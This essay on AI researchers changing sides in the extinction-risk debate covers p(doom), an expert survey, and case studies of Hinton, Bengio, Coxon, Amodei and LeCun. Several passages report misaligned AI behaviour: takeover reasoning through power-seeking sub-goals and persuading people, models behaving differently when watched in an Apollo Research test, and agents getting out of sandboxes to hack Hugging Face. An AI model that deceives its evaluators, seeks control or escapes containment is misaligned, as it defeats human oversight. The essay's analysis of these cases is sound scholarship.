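# Changing sides on AI risk: conversions and defections between optimists and pessimists

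## The two camps and what counts as changing sides

AI researchers, company executives and writers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster from which humanity could never recover. This became a public question in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, became alarmed. That year, many leading scientists and executives also signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others have since changed their position in public, some toward alarm and some away from it. It is often hard to tell from the headlines exactly what they changed.

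Much of the argument is about AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of what people do with their minds at least as well as they do; superintelligence is AI far beyond that. Alignment is the problem of getting such systems to reliably pursue human values and interests, which is roughly how *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines it. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will match or exceed human ability at most cognitive work. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 1%. P(doom) was insiders' shorthand until September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set off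 what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic over the odds that AI researchers assign to catastrophe.

### What each camp believes

The pessimist camp holds that advanced AI carries a substantial chance of catastrophe unless its development changes course. Critics call its members doomers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has made this case for some twenty years, lays it out in Phillips and Yudkowsky, a Spectator conversation from September 2025. He argues that developers grow these systems more than they build them, so nobody knows what goes on inside. In his view, a system much smarter than people may kill them without hating them, either as a side effect of doing something else or because it calculates that stopping them would get it more of what it wants. He adds that a small mistake with a system that strong leaves nobody alive to try again. His colleague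 Nate Soares likewise argues on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die along the way. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, so the danger does not depend on anyone giving the machine a malicious goal.

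The optimist camp holds that advanced AI will probably go well, and that catastrophe is too unlikely to justify slowing down. Its members reject different steps of the pessimist argument. Some expect AI to remain a tool that has no drives of its own and that people can switch off. Others doubt that intelligence quickly turns into power. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) quotes Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, who says that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into armies and governments that took decades to evolve.

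The accelerationists are at the far end of the optimist camp. They want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and their online movement is called e/acc, for "effective accelerationism". In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely says they fear that AI is moving too slowly and that regulators will stifle the industry. Not all optimists go that far, and there are positions in between, such as the "defensive acceleration" of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

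People's own labels are a poor guide to where they stand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls himself an optimist but gives a 25% chance to a "really, really bad outcome", according to the blogger newellstreet in *On AI Doom*. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert counts "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" among the most extreme views of risk, so he could class as extreme pessimism what Amodei calls optimism.

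### How experts' opinions cluster

Field's survey bears directly on whether there are really two camps or just a spread of opinion. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that supported Field's own work. Field took nine statements from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts and asked respondents to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements are most relevant here.

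| Statement | Share agreeing | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
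| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this group of answers the view of AI as a controllable tool. Answers to the last two statements also went together, and he calls that group the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who held the tool view wanted AGI sooner. The professions differed least on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, though that looks like the most contentious premise, and differed a great deal on whether an off switch would work. But the safety researchers' averages come from ten people at most.

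The two camps are better pictured as two ends of a range, with many working researchers in the middle. Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews, but his data show only that certain beliefs are correlated, which doesn't establish that people fall into two separate groups. His percentages suggest that they don't, since 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% think the risks are overstated, which means at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

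Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% knew at most its name. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. That may be so, but worried people also have more reason to read the safety literature, and the link is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

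He also tested persuasion by randomly assigning each respondent one of four texts: three warnings about technology and a magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Respondents also chose whether to take a survey about AI safety, so the 77% cannot be taken as the share of the whole field.

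### Five things a person can change

Someone who has "changed their mind about AI" may have changed any of five things: their belief about how capable AI will become, their timeline, their p(doom), the policy they prefer, or their employer and allegiance. These often change together, so people confuse them, but one can change without the others.

Take capability first. Write A for the arrival of AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, and C for a catastrophe that it causes. Then

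p(doom) = P(A) × P(C | A),

that is, the chance that such AI arrives, times the chance of catastrophe if it does. Two people can reach the same low number by opposite routes. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one gives A only 5%, because she thinks the technology is a dead end, but would put the danger at 50% if it arrived. Her p(doom) is 2.5%. Another gives A 90% and the danger 3%, for a p(doom) of 2.7%. Now let both become certain that powerful AI is coming. Her p(doom) leaps to 50%, and his creeps up to 3%. News about capability alone can therefore alarm one person and leave the other where he was.

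People can also change their timelines without changing their view of the danger. Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety in late 2025, after a disappointing release from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and amid talk of an AI bubble. Most of them said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, but they remained as committed as before. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and the author of a standard textbook on AI, told him that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even a thirty-year horizon would call for a lot of people to work on the problem. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, drew the opposite conclusion from the same news and declared the doomer narratives wrong. A longer timeline can lower p(doom), since it leaves more time to solve alignment, but someone who lengthens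 their timeline hasn't changed their view of the danger unless they also draw that conclusion.

People's policy positions and job changes are easier to observe than their beliefs, so they dominate the news. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Signing such a letter shows what a person wants done, but not whether that person was less worried the year before. The resignations that Lichtenberg lists don't show a change in belief either. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Both had already been concerned with safety as part of their jobs.

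For these reasons, a change in p(doom) counts here as a conversion only if it is large and moves the person from one camp to the other. Any other change in a stated probability or forecast is an update. A defection is a public conversion by someone with standing in the camp they leave. No agreed number divides the camps, but people's stated figures give a rough idea. LeCun's is below 1%, Lichtenberg puts Hinton's at 10% to 20%, and newellstreet gives 20% for Elon Musk. Someone who goes from 1% to 15% has converted, while a move from 15% to 40% is a big update within the pessimist camp. Moves that end at 4% or 5% are ambiguous, and it is more honest to report them that way than to force them into a tally.

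There is a serious objection to sorting people by the probability they give. Camps in any political dispute consist of people who want the same thing and stand up for each other, and hardly anybody joins one by stating a probability. This is consistent with Field's results, in which when respondents wanted AGI built was among the strongest correlates of how seriously they took the risk. A probability also doesn't settle what to do. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity might not survive is enough to call for precautions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei both signed the 2023 extinction statement and went on building. Since a person at 1% can campaign for caution and a person at 25% can run an AI company, the number seems a doubtful way to sort them.

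The objection is right about how people behave. Each person has, in effect, a threshold p(doom) above which they would accept slowing down. It depends on how they weigh future generations, what they expect of China or rival companies, and how much they hope for from AI in medicine and science. A person's policy position can change because their p(doom) has risen past the threshold or because the threshold has dropped. Only in the first case has the person learned, or come to believe, something new about the danger, so only that case bears on whether evidence moves people in this dispute. Defining sides by policy would mix the two cases. Defining them by loyalty would be worse, because social ties would become part of what changing sides means, and nobody could then ask whether those ties prevent it.

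Many people never state a p(doom), so their beliefs have to be inferred from the policies they support and what they say. Any count will therefore miss people who have changed their minds but kept quiet.

### Four hard cases

In April 2023, Sarah Constantin, a writer on science and technology, published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", which argued mainly that machine-learning models were not on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She took that back in *Rethinking AI*, a follow-up probably from mid-2024. She had underrated the industry by assuming that nobody would fund ambitious, unfashionable research, but investors then put hundreds of millions of dollars into robots. She now bets that companies will eventually create minds as intelligent as ours. She still thinks that an AI which learns only from text will not master the physical world without running experiments,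 and that current models lack real goal-seeking. She is "still not worried", and she sympathizes mostly with developers rather than with activists who want regulation.

Constantin greatly raised her estimate of P(A) but gave none for P(C | A). She says she does not know what to expect once AGI exists and has not thought hard about it. She has withdrawn an argument without adopting the opposite conclusion, so this is not a conversion. Her position is unstable, though, because with P(A) high, her p(doom) depends almost entirely on P(C | A), and trying to estimate that could put her in either camp.

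Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his timelines in both directions without leaving the pessimist camp. He used to work at OpenAI and is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems learn to automate AI research, outwit their makers and wipe out humanity. The scenario had AI reaching fully autonomous coding by about 2027. During 2025 he and his collaborators moved their forecasts later, and by January 2026, according to eWeek, their revised outlook put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer 2034. eWeek described this as backpedaling by a "leading AI doomsayer". In 2026 he moved his timeline earlier again. He was revising when he expected advanced AI to arrive, which is a separate question from p(doom). While his timeline was lengthening, he told Lovely that AI policy seemed to be getting worse, and he called the triumphant posts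 from Washington "deranged and/or dishonest". His revisions were updates, and they are to his credit because he changed a published forecast as the evidence came in.

Jacob Coxon's resignation set off the panic of September 2026. Coxon, who was 27, had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Within days more than 100 million people had seen the post. Much of the coverage presented him as a man who had become frightened of what he was building, but the resignation alone does not show whether his beliefs had changed.

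His own account supports both readings. In The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of Harry Booth's interview for TIME, he cites two conclusions, that progress is speeding up and that it is not under control, rather than any single discovery. He "definitely" regrets his earlier work, though he adds that the world looked very different three years ago. That sounds like a changed belief. But he also says it takes time to absorb emotionally that the whole thing might go wrong, which sounds as if he accepted the argument well before it affected him emotionally. If so, his case is the reverse of Constantin's, since she gave up her argument but stayed calm. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

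Coxon's view of the danger does not explain his resignation, because colleagues with much the same view stayed. He says that he talked to many of them before he left and found broad agreement that the industry's course was dangerous. He thinks they stayed out of fatalism, reasoning that the race is happening and the best anyone can do is make their own work as safe as possible. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and kept his job, replied to the post that Coxon was correct, that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

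Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked toward AGI, argues that Coxon never changed sides. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, says that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined either company. He cites a 2021 fellowship at a London college for political technology and a 2022 scholarship from a foundation close to effective altruism, a movement in which many members fear AI. This evidence is thin, because Goertzel learned of the scholarship second-hand and calls the exact sum online gossip, and taking a grant from people worried about AI does not establish what the recipient believed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of both the AI companies and the doomers, is fairer to Coxon but more critical of his message. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, written two days after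 the resignation, defends Coxon against what Marcus calls lies about his career, but says that only some of Coxon's claims are true, while others are speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus values the thread as testimony about how people inside the two companies think, but rejects the prediction that humanity might be gone by 2030.

Marcus's sorting is useful here too. Coxon is a good source on opinion inside the labs, which seems to have been grim for some time. His own conversion is unproven, because he published no low p(doom) in 2023 to compare with his view in 2026. On the public record, he changed employers and became more willing to speak. His timeline probably shortened as well.

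Amodei responded that month that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and he called for a slowdown. By the definition used here, he was already in the pessimist camp, whatever he calls himself, because he had signed the extinction statement three years earlier and the 25% that newellstreet reports is well above Hubinger's floor. His response looked like a defection because he heads a leading AI company, but only his policy changed, and only partly. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, describes what Amodei published as a plan to keep building, and infers that he and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts. That seems right about the danger, but they did disagree about whether a person who believes such things should help to build the technology.

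Amodei is also the hardest case for the definition. A newspaper reader could reasonably say that the head of Anthropic changed sides in September 2026, from those who race to those who want to slow down, and in politics that may matter more than anyone's p(doom). But nothing in his move suggests that new evidence had made him think AI more dangerous, though it may have. He could equally have decided that the public was finally ready to listen, or that his competitors might agree to slow down too.

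### People who thought AI was hype

Many commentators belong to neither camp because they do not think advanced AI is coming. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, writing as mostlysignssomeportents (2026) in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, says that AI is not intelligent, that current techniques will not make it intelligent, and that worrying about the possibility is at best a distraction and at worst a marketing ploy. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the companies' recklessness. Marcus is close to this group. He told AFP in June 2023 that the existential threat might be "overblown" (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023), and his view on this has hardly changed since.

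These people have a low p(doom), but they don't belong with the optimists because their policies and reasons differ. Many of them want AI companies regulated, as does the wider school that Lovely labels "AI ethics", which regards AGI as science fiction or a scam. An optimist has considered very powerful AI and expects it to turn out well, whereas someone who thinks AI is hype puts P(A) near zero and may never have formed a view about the rest.

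When someone who dismissed AI as hype becomes alarmed, as some did once AI systems began to solve famous problems in mathematics, the change is mostly in what they believe machines can do. They have entered the dispute for the first time, on the pessimist side. An optimist who becomes alarmed already expected capable machines, and has instead changed their view of how those machines will behave or whether people can keep control of them. Constantin's 2023 essay was closer to the hype position than its title suggests, because it was based on what the models could not do. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman is among the people who became alarmed later, and whether each of them changed sides or entered the dispute for the first time depends on what they thought AI was before they began to fear it.

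## Hinton and Bengio: from confidence to alarm in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent their careers trying to build intelligent machines and expected someone to succeed eventually. Until 2023 they were optimists, assuming that this would do more good than harm. They became alarmed within a few months of each other, and both have explained why in some detail. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, saw the same AI systems and remained an optimist.

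### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton worked on neural networks, programs inspired by the brain that learn by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between many simple units. For 49 of the 50 years he worked on them, he assumed that the brain did the job better, he told Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, an interview he gave on the day the news broke that he was leaving Google. He worried that people would misuse AI, for instance to build autonomous weapons or spread fake news, but he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that it would wipe out humanity. He thought any real threat was at least 30 to 50 years off, according to 立平坐看云起 (2026), in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者*, a profile on the Chinese site Huxiu.

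Hinton gives two reasons for changing his mind. One was a conversation in which PaLM, a large language model at Google, explained why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus. He had been telling people for years that machines would not be able to do this for a long time, and his prediction was wrong. Still, a single good answer is weak evidence of what a system can do in general.

The other reason came from his research. A page of interview notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying he changed his mind because of his work at Google, where he was trying to design language models that would run on analog hardware and use much less power. Analog hardware computes with physical quantities such as voltages instead of the exact numbers a digital computer uses. This takes little energy, but no two devices behave in quite the same way. The brain is closer to analog hardware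 and runs on about 30 watts.

Hinton's difficulty was backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. It runs an example forward through the network, compares the output with the right answer, then works backward to find how much each weight contributed to the error. As he explained to the investment firm Radical Ventures, the backward step needs a perfect model of what every unit did on the way forward. Low-power analog hardware cannot provide that model, while digital hardware can but uses a lot of energy. Hinton came to appreciate what digital computers make possible while looking for an alternative to them.

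Huxiu's profile dates the realisation to early 2023, when Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was, as TIME quotes him, "just not scaled up quite as big". When CBS News asked him in March how likely the technology was to wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By early May he was telling Lazarus that there was "a significant chance" of that happening and that he had not slept properly for months. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, attributes the change to OpenAI's GPT-4, but that model came out in March, so it probably strengthened a conclusion Hinton had already reached.

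Hinton's departure from Google was less of a protest than the headlines suggested. He gave Lazarus three reasons: at 75 he found technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google's conduct without seeming to speak for his employer, and he knew that people who work for an organisation censor themselves. He thought Google had behaved responsibly by holding its chatbots back until competition from Microsoft forced it to release them. He did not ask for a pause, because he saw no chance of getting one while the United States and China were competing. He said he had no real regrets, since for most of his career the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote. By December 2024 he was a little harder on himself, saying in Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner.

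Hinton had published no p(doom) before 2023, so nobody can say how much it rose. But this was a defection, because he went from ignoring the danger to calling it significant and was among the most respected figures in the field. His earlier belief is on record in his own words, while the public evidence about Jacob Coxon includes no such statement.

### Why digital copies can learn faster than people

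A neural network's weights hold everything it has learned. On digital hardware, the same weights produce the same behaviour on any suitable machine, so a company can run thousands of copies of one network at once. In his lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes how these copies can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes.

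Suppose that K copies start with the same weights, w. Copy number k studies its own batch of data and works out a change, Δₖ, that would reduce its errors on that batch. All the copies then adopt the same new weights:

w(new) = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ + … + Δ_K) / K.

If the batches are the same size and each change is one plain step of training, averaging the changes gives exactly the step that a single copy would have taken after studying all K batches. If the copies train separately for longer before they average, the match is only approximate. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from November 2023, Hinton uses the example of 10,000 copies. Each would benefit from 10,000 batches in roughly the time it takes to study one.

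People can't share knowledge this way because every brain is wired differently. Hinton says a list of all the connection strengths in someone else's brain would be of no use to him. A teacher can only produce outputs, mostly sentences, and the pupil has to adjust their own brain until it produces similar ones. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. But anyone who has stored the weights of a digital network can run it again on a new machine.

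A rough calculation gives an idea of the difference in speed. Bengio, who adopted Hinton's argument, puts the information in human speech at 39 bits per second. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits, so reading it aloud would take

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 410 billion seconds ≈ 13,000 years.

A data-centre link that carries 100 billion bits per second would transfer the same model in 160 seconds.

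The calculation exaggerates the gap. A good sentence can teach a lot to a listener who already has most of the background, one book can teach millions of readers, and most of the bits that copies exchange contain little that is new. But the link is about 2.6 billion times as fast as speech, so even if only one bit in a thousand were worth sending, the machines would still be ahead by a factor of more than two million.

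Hinton made a second, weaker argument in 2023. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the technology behind ChatGPT at no more than a trillion, yet he reckoned GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, according to Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*. On those figures, the model stores at least 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection, and Hinton suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain. But people use many of their connections to see, move and keep their balance, and a language model needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hinton answered the second point by saying that systems like GPT-4 learn new things quickly once trained. Educated people do too, so this does little to show that the machine's method of learning is better.

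The argument about copies is still strong without it. It gives a specific reason, based on how the hardware works, to expect that machines can take in far more experience than any person. The argument doesn't show that they will reason better from the same experience, or how soon they will surpass people at most work.

### From better learning to danger

All of this is evidence about P(A), the chance that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity arrives. P(C | A), the chance of a catastrophe if it does, needs a separate argument. Hinton makes a conditional claim in his abstract, that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably could not stop it. He adds that such systems should be less prone to war than humans are, because they did not evolve.

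Hinton's main explanation for why a machine would seek control is instrumental convergence, which he describes in terms of sub-goals. A useful system has to set its own sub-goals, just as a traveller who wants to fly to America first has to get to an airport, and gaining control is a sub-goal that serves almost any end. Hinton told WNYC Studios that this takes no ego, just as a chess computer has no self that longs to win but still does everything it can to win. He argues that keeping such a system away from the controls would not help much, since it could talk people into operating them.

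He also argues that if several advanced systems exist and one is better at copying itself, that one will spread. He told Lazarus that being nice to humans may not help it do so. This is compatible with the remark about war, despite the apparent tension, because a system that did not evolve could still begin to evolve once its copies compete. He says he knows of only one good example of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, a mother and her baby, and that it took a lot of evolution to produce.

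The obvious objection is that the ability to learn doesn't give a system a motive to seek power. A system could read every medical journal without wanting anything. The usefulness of control doesn't establish that a system will seize it, just as most people could use more power but few try to take it by force. Developers also train these systems to follow instructions and respect limits, and a system that had really learned those limits would not try to take control.

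Hinton replies that nobody knows how to make sure the limits hold. He told WNYC Studios that the open question is whether people can give AI goals that keep it from ever wanting to take over, and that this technical problem would remain even if governments did everything right. He claims that people are building something that may soon be smarter than they are without a reliable way to determine what it wants, not that machines will certainly want power. That is enough to justify concern, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which the testing group Apollo Research let models discover a fake memo saying they would not be deployed if they failed an evaluation. Several models then followed the evaluators' wishes more closely during the test than afterwards. The experiment is evidence that models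 can deceive their overseers in pursuit of a goal, though Wright concedes that the goals were harmless and had been given to the models by people.

Another critic objects to the word "intelligence" itself. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on an investment firm's website, opposes Hinton by name. It argues mainly that nobody has defined intelligence in a way that would let us prove anything about a superintelligence, whereas computer scientists have a precise theory of hard problems, which nobody, however clever, knows how to solve efficiently. Planning the shortest route through many cities is one such problem, and breaking good encryption depends on solving others. The essay concludes that any AI would face the same limits as people, so talk of godlike machines is mistaken.

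That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that a superintelligence could do anything, but Hinton has to show only that machines can outdo people at the tasks that give someone power. Humans came to dominate other animals without solving any of these problems efficiently, and persuading an official or finding a badly protected server may not require solving one either.

The weakest part of Hinton's case in 2023 was his probability estimate. He first refused to give Lazarus one, then said that if there are two possibilities and you understand very little, you should say 50%. He presented this as a loose summary of the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, but the rule is unreliable because the answer depends on how you count the possibilities. If you count three, such as extinction, a lesser disaster and a good outcome, the same rule gives extinction a probability of one third.

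Hinton's estimates of the risk have been hard to pin down ever since. In October 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Benčić (2026) in *Čuveni nobelovac*. Days later, the headline of Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as saying that he was not a doomer and put the chance at 1%. Calling an estimate reasonable is weaker than adopting it, and he may have had different outcomes in mind. The 1% figure alone would put him close to LeCun, but the rest of what he says leaves him in the pessimist camp, even though he has since found some grounds for hope. In November he said that humanity might turn out to have been better off without AI, Robert Booth (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*. He had told WNYC Studios nearly the same thing three years earlier, when he compared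 AI to fossil fuels, so this pessimism was not new.

### Bengio's two steps

Bengio understood the argument for AI's dangers about four years before he acted on it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he published in August 2023, he recalled reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of machines smarter than people, in 2019. He still believed then that AI research was on a good course overall. He already cared about the effects of his work and had helped draw up the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018. But he thought the field needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and that extinction was a matter for the distant future.

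His reasons at the time were consistent. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and society would enjoy large benefits long before then. The eventual systems would probably look nothing like current ones, so it was hard to see how anyone could design safety measures for them yet. The other reasons depend on the long timeline. If human-level AI is close, there is less time to enjoy the benefits safely, and the systems that need controlling may well resemble today's.

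When ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, which confirmed his view that AI was a long way from "system 2" abilities, his term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical, because the system had largely mastered language, which he and many of his colleagues had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, though as far as he could tell its makers had changed nothing fundamental and had just used more computing power and longer training or better data.

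Bengio had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning required ingredients that neural networks lacked, but GPT-4 suggested that scale alone could supply part of what was missing. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he hoped would supply the rest. If scale had closed some of the gap and his method might close more, his earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" no longer made sense. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Hinton gave the same range in his Nobel interview but put only a 50% chance on it.

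In the spring of 2023 Bengio signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He was worried about misuse as well as loss of control. A malicious user could easily adapt a harmless model for harmful purposes with prompts or a little extra training, and AutoGPT had just shown how little it took to turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. He then read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Hinton set out the argument about digital copies in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, "Two Paths to Intelligence" (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). Bengio cites it as a reason to expect that human-level AI would very soon become superhuman. He had signed the letter before that lecture, so his change of mind was not simply a response to Hinton's.

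Bengio is the clearest example of someone whose view of the danger changed because he came to expect superhuman AI sooner. He had accepted since 2019 that such an AI might be hard to control, but he saw no reason to think that anyone alive would have to deal with one. Russell says that the case for concern does not depend on imminence, and in principle he is right, but Bengio became alarmed only once the prospect seemed imminent.

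Bengio writes openly about the role emotion played. After a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, he objected that he had never said so. He had said that the situation was hard for people who had built their identity around doing something useful for humanity. Most researchers want to think of themselves as good, he writes, so they push aside doubts about their work or look for reassuring arguments, and he admits that he had been "looking the other way". He also writes about his grandchild, then 20 months old, and says that on some days he wishes he could go back to before 2023, when these doubts didn't trouble him.

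A sceptic could say that fear for his grandchild distorted Bengio's judgement. Loving a child might lower the p(doom) at which a person would accept slowing down, but it shouldn't raise the p(doom) itself. Still, most of the emotional pressures Bengio describes discouraged him from changing his mind. His reputation and his sense of having done good gave him reasons to keep believing that AI research was beneficial, and changing his mind did some harm to both. He doesn't claim to be free of bias now, and he asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine why they feel certain.

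By 2024 Bengio had also turned his research toward designing AI that would behave well even if it became smarter than people, and he was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety with 75 experts, according to Pillay's *Yoshua Bengio* (2024). He has since become more hopeful that there is a technical solution, but he was still warning about AI in November 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

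### Why LeCun did not move

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs. He remains the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply worried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he called Dario Amodei "deluded". He also has reasons for his view, but the insults got most of the attention.

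LeCun set out several of them in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only plays back knowledge that people have already gathered. It does not understand the physical world, he said, and doing so would require an entirely new kind of system that can predict what happens next. He argued that an all-powerful AI cannot suddenly appear and rule over people, because progress comes gradually and in separate fields. He thinks developing AI with suitable safety standards is safer than building a jet.

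LeCun and Bengio both started from the belief that language models lacked something essential. Bengio saw GPT-4 reason better than earlier models without any new ingredient, and concluded that less was missing than he had thought. LeCun puts more weight on what the models still cannot do, especially in the physical world. Both readings are reasonable, but LeCun's has become harder to defend because it treats mathematics and software as exceptions. These are big exceptions, since AI has solved famous mathematical problems this year and AI research is itself done in software.

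LeCun also has a stake in the answer. His company, AMI Labs, is a bet on a different approach, and Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that he was warning of a bubble in his rivals' business while raising $1 billion for his own. He was an optimist before the company existed, so it can't be the source of his optimism, but it does give him a reason to keep saying that language models fall short. If AMI Labs succeeds, its systems will have the abilities whose absence, in his view, makes current AI harmless. His optimism therefore can't rest for long on the limits of today's models, and depends mostly on his belief that engineers can keep more capable systems safe.

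The incidents of 2026 tested that belief. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He regards such failures as entirely preventable. He may well be right about the cause, but his description is close to what Hinton fears, a system that pursues its assigned goal in a way its makers did not want. LeCun concludes that developers need better sandboxes, while Hinton would ask how long any sandbox can hold a system smarter than its makers.

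Wright also disputes LeCun's claim that researchers understand their models well enough to rule out large, dark surprises. He answers that AI has recently produced many surprises. Nobody set out to teach language models to write code or to work out what another person is thinking, and both abilities emerged from training before engineers began to refine them. That seems to me the best argument against LeCun's confidence, though surprising abilities aren't necessarily dangerous.

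LeCun now disagrees most sharply with Hinton and Bengio about how fast AI will improve. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. LeCun's comparison with jets depends on this not happening. Engineers made aircraft safe over decades by studying crashes. They could do the same with AI if it improves gradually enough for the early failures to be small, but an intelligence explosion might not leave them enough time.

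## Vitalik Buterin's middle position: defensive acceleration

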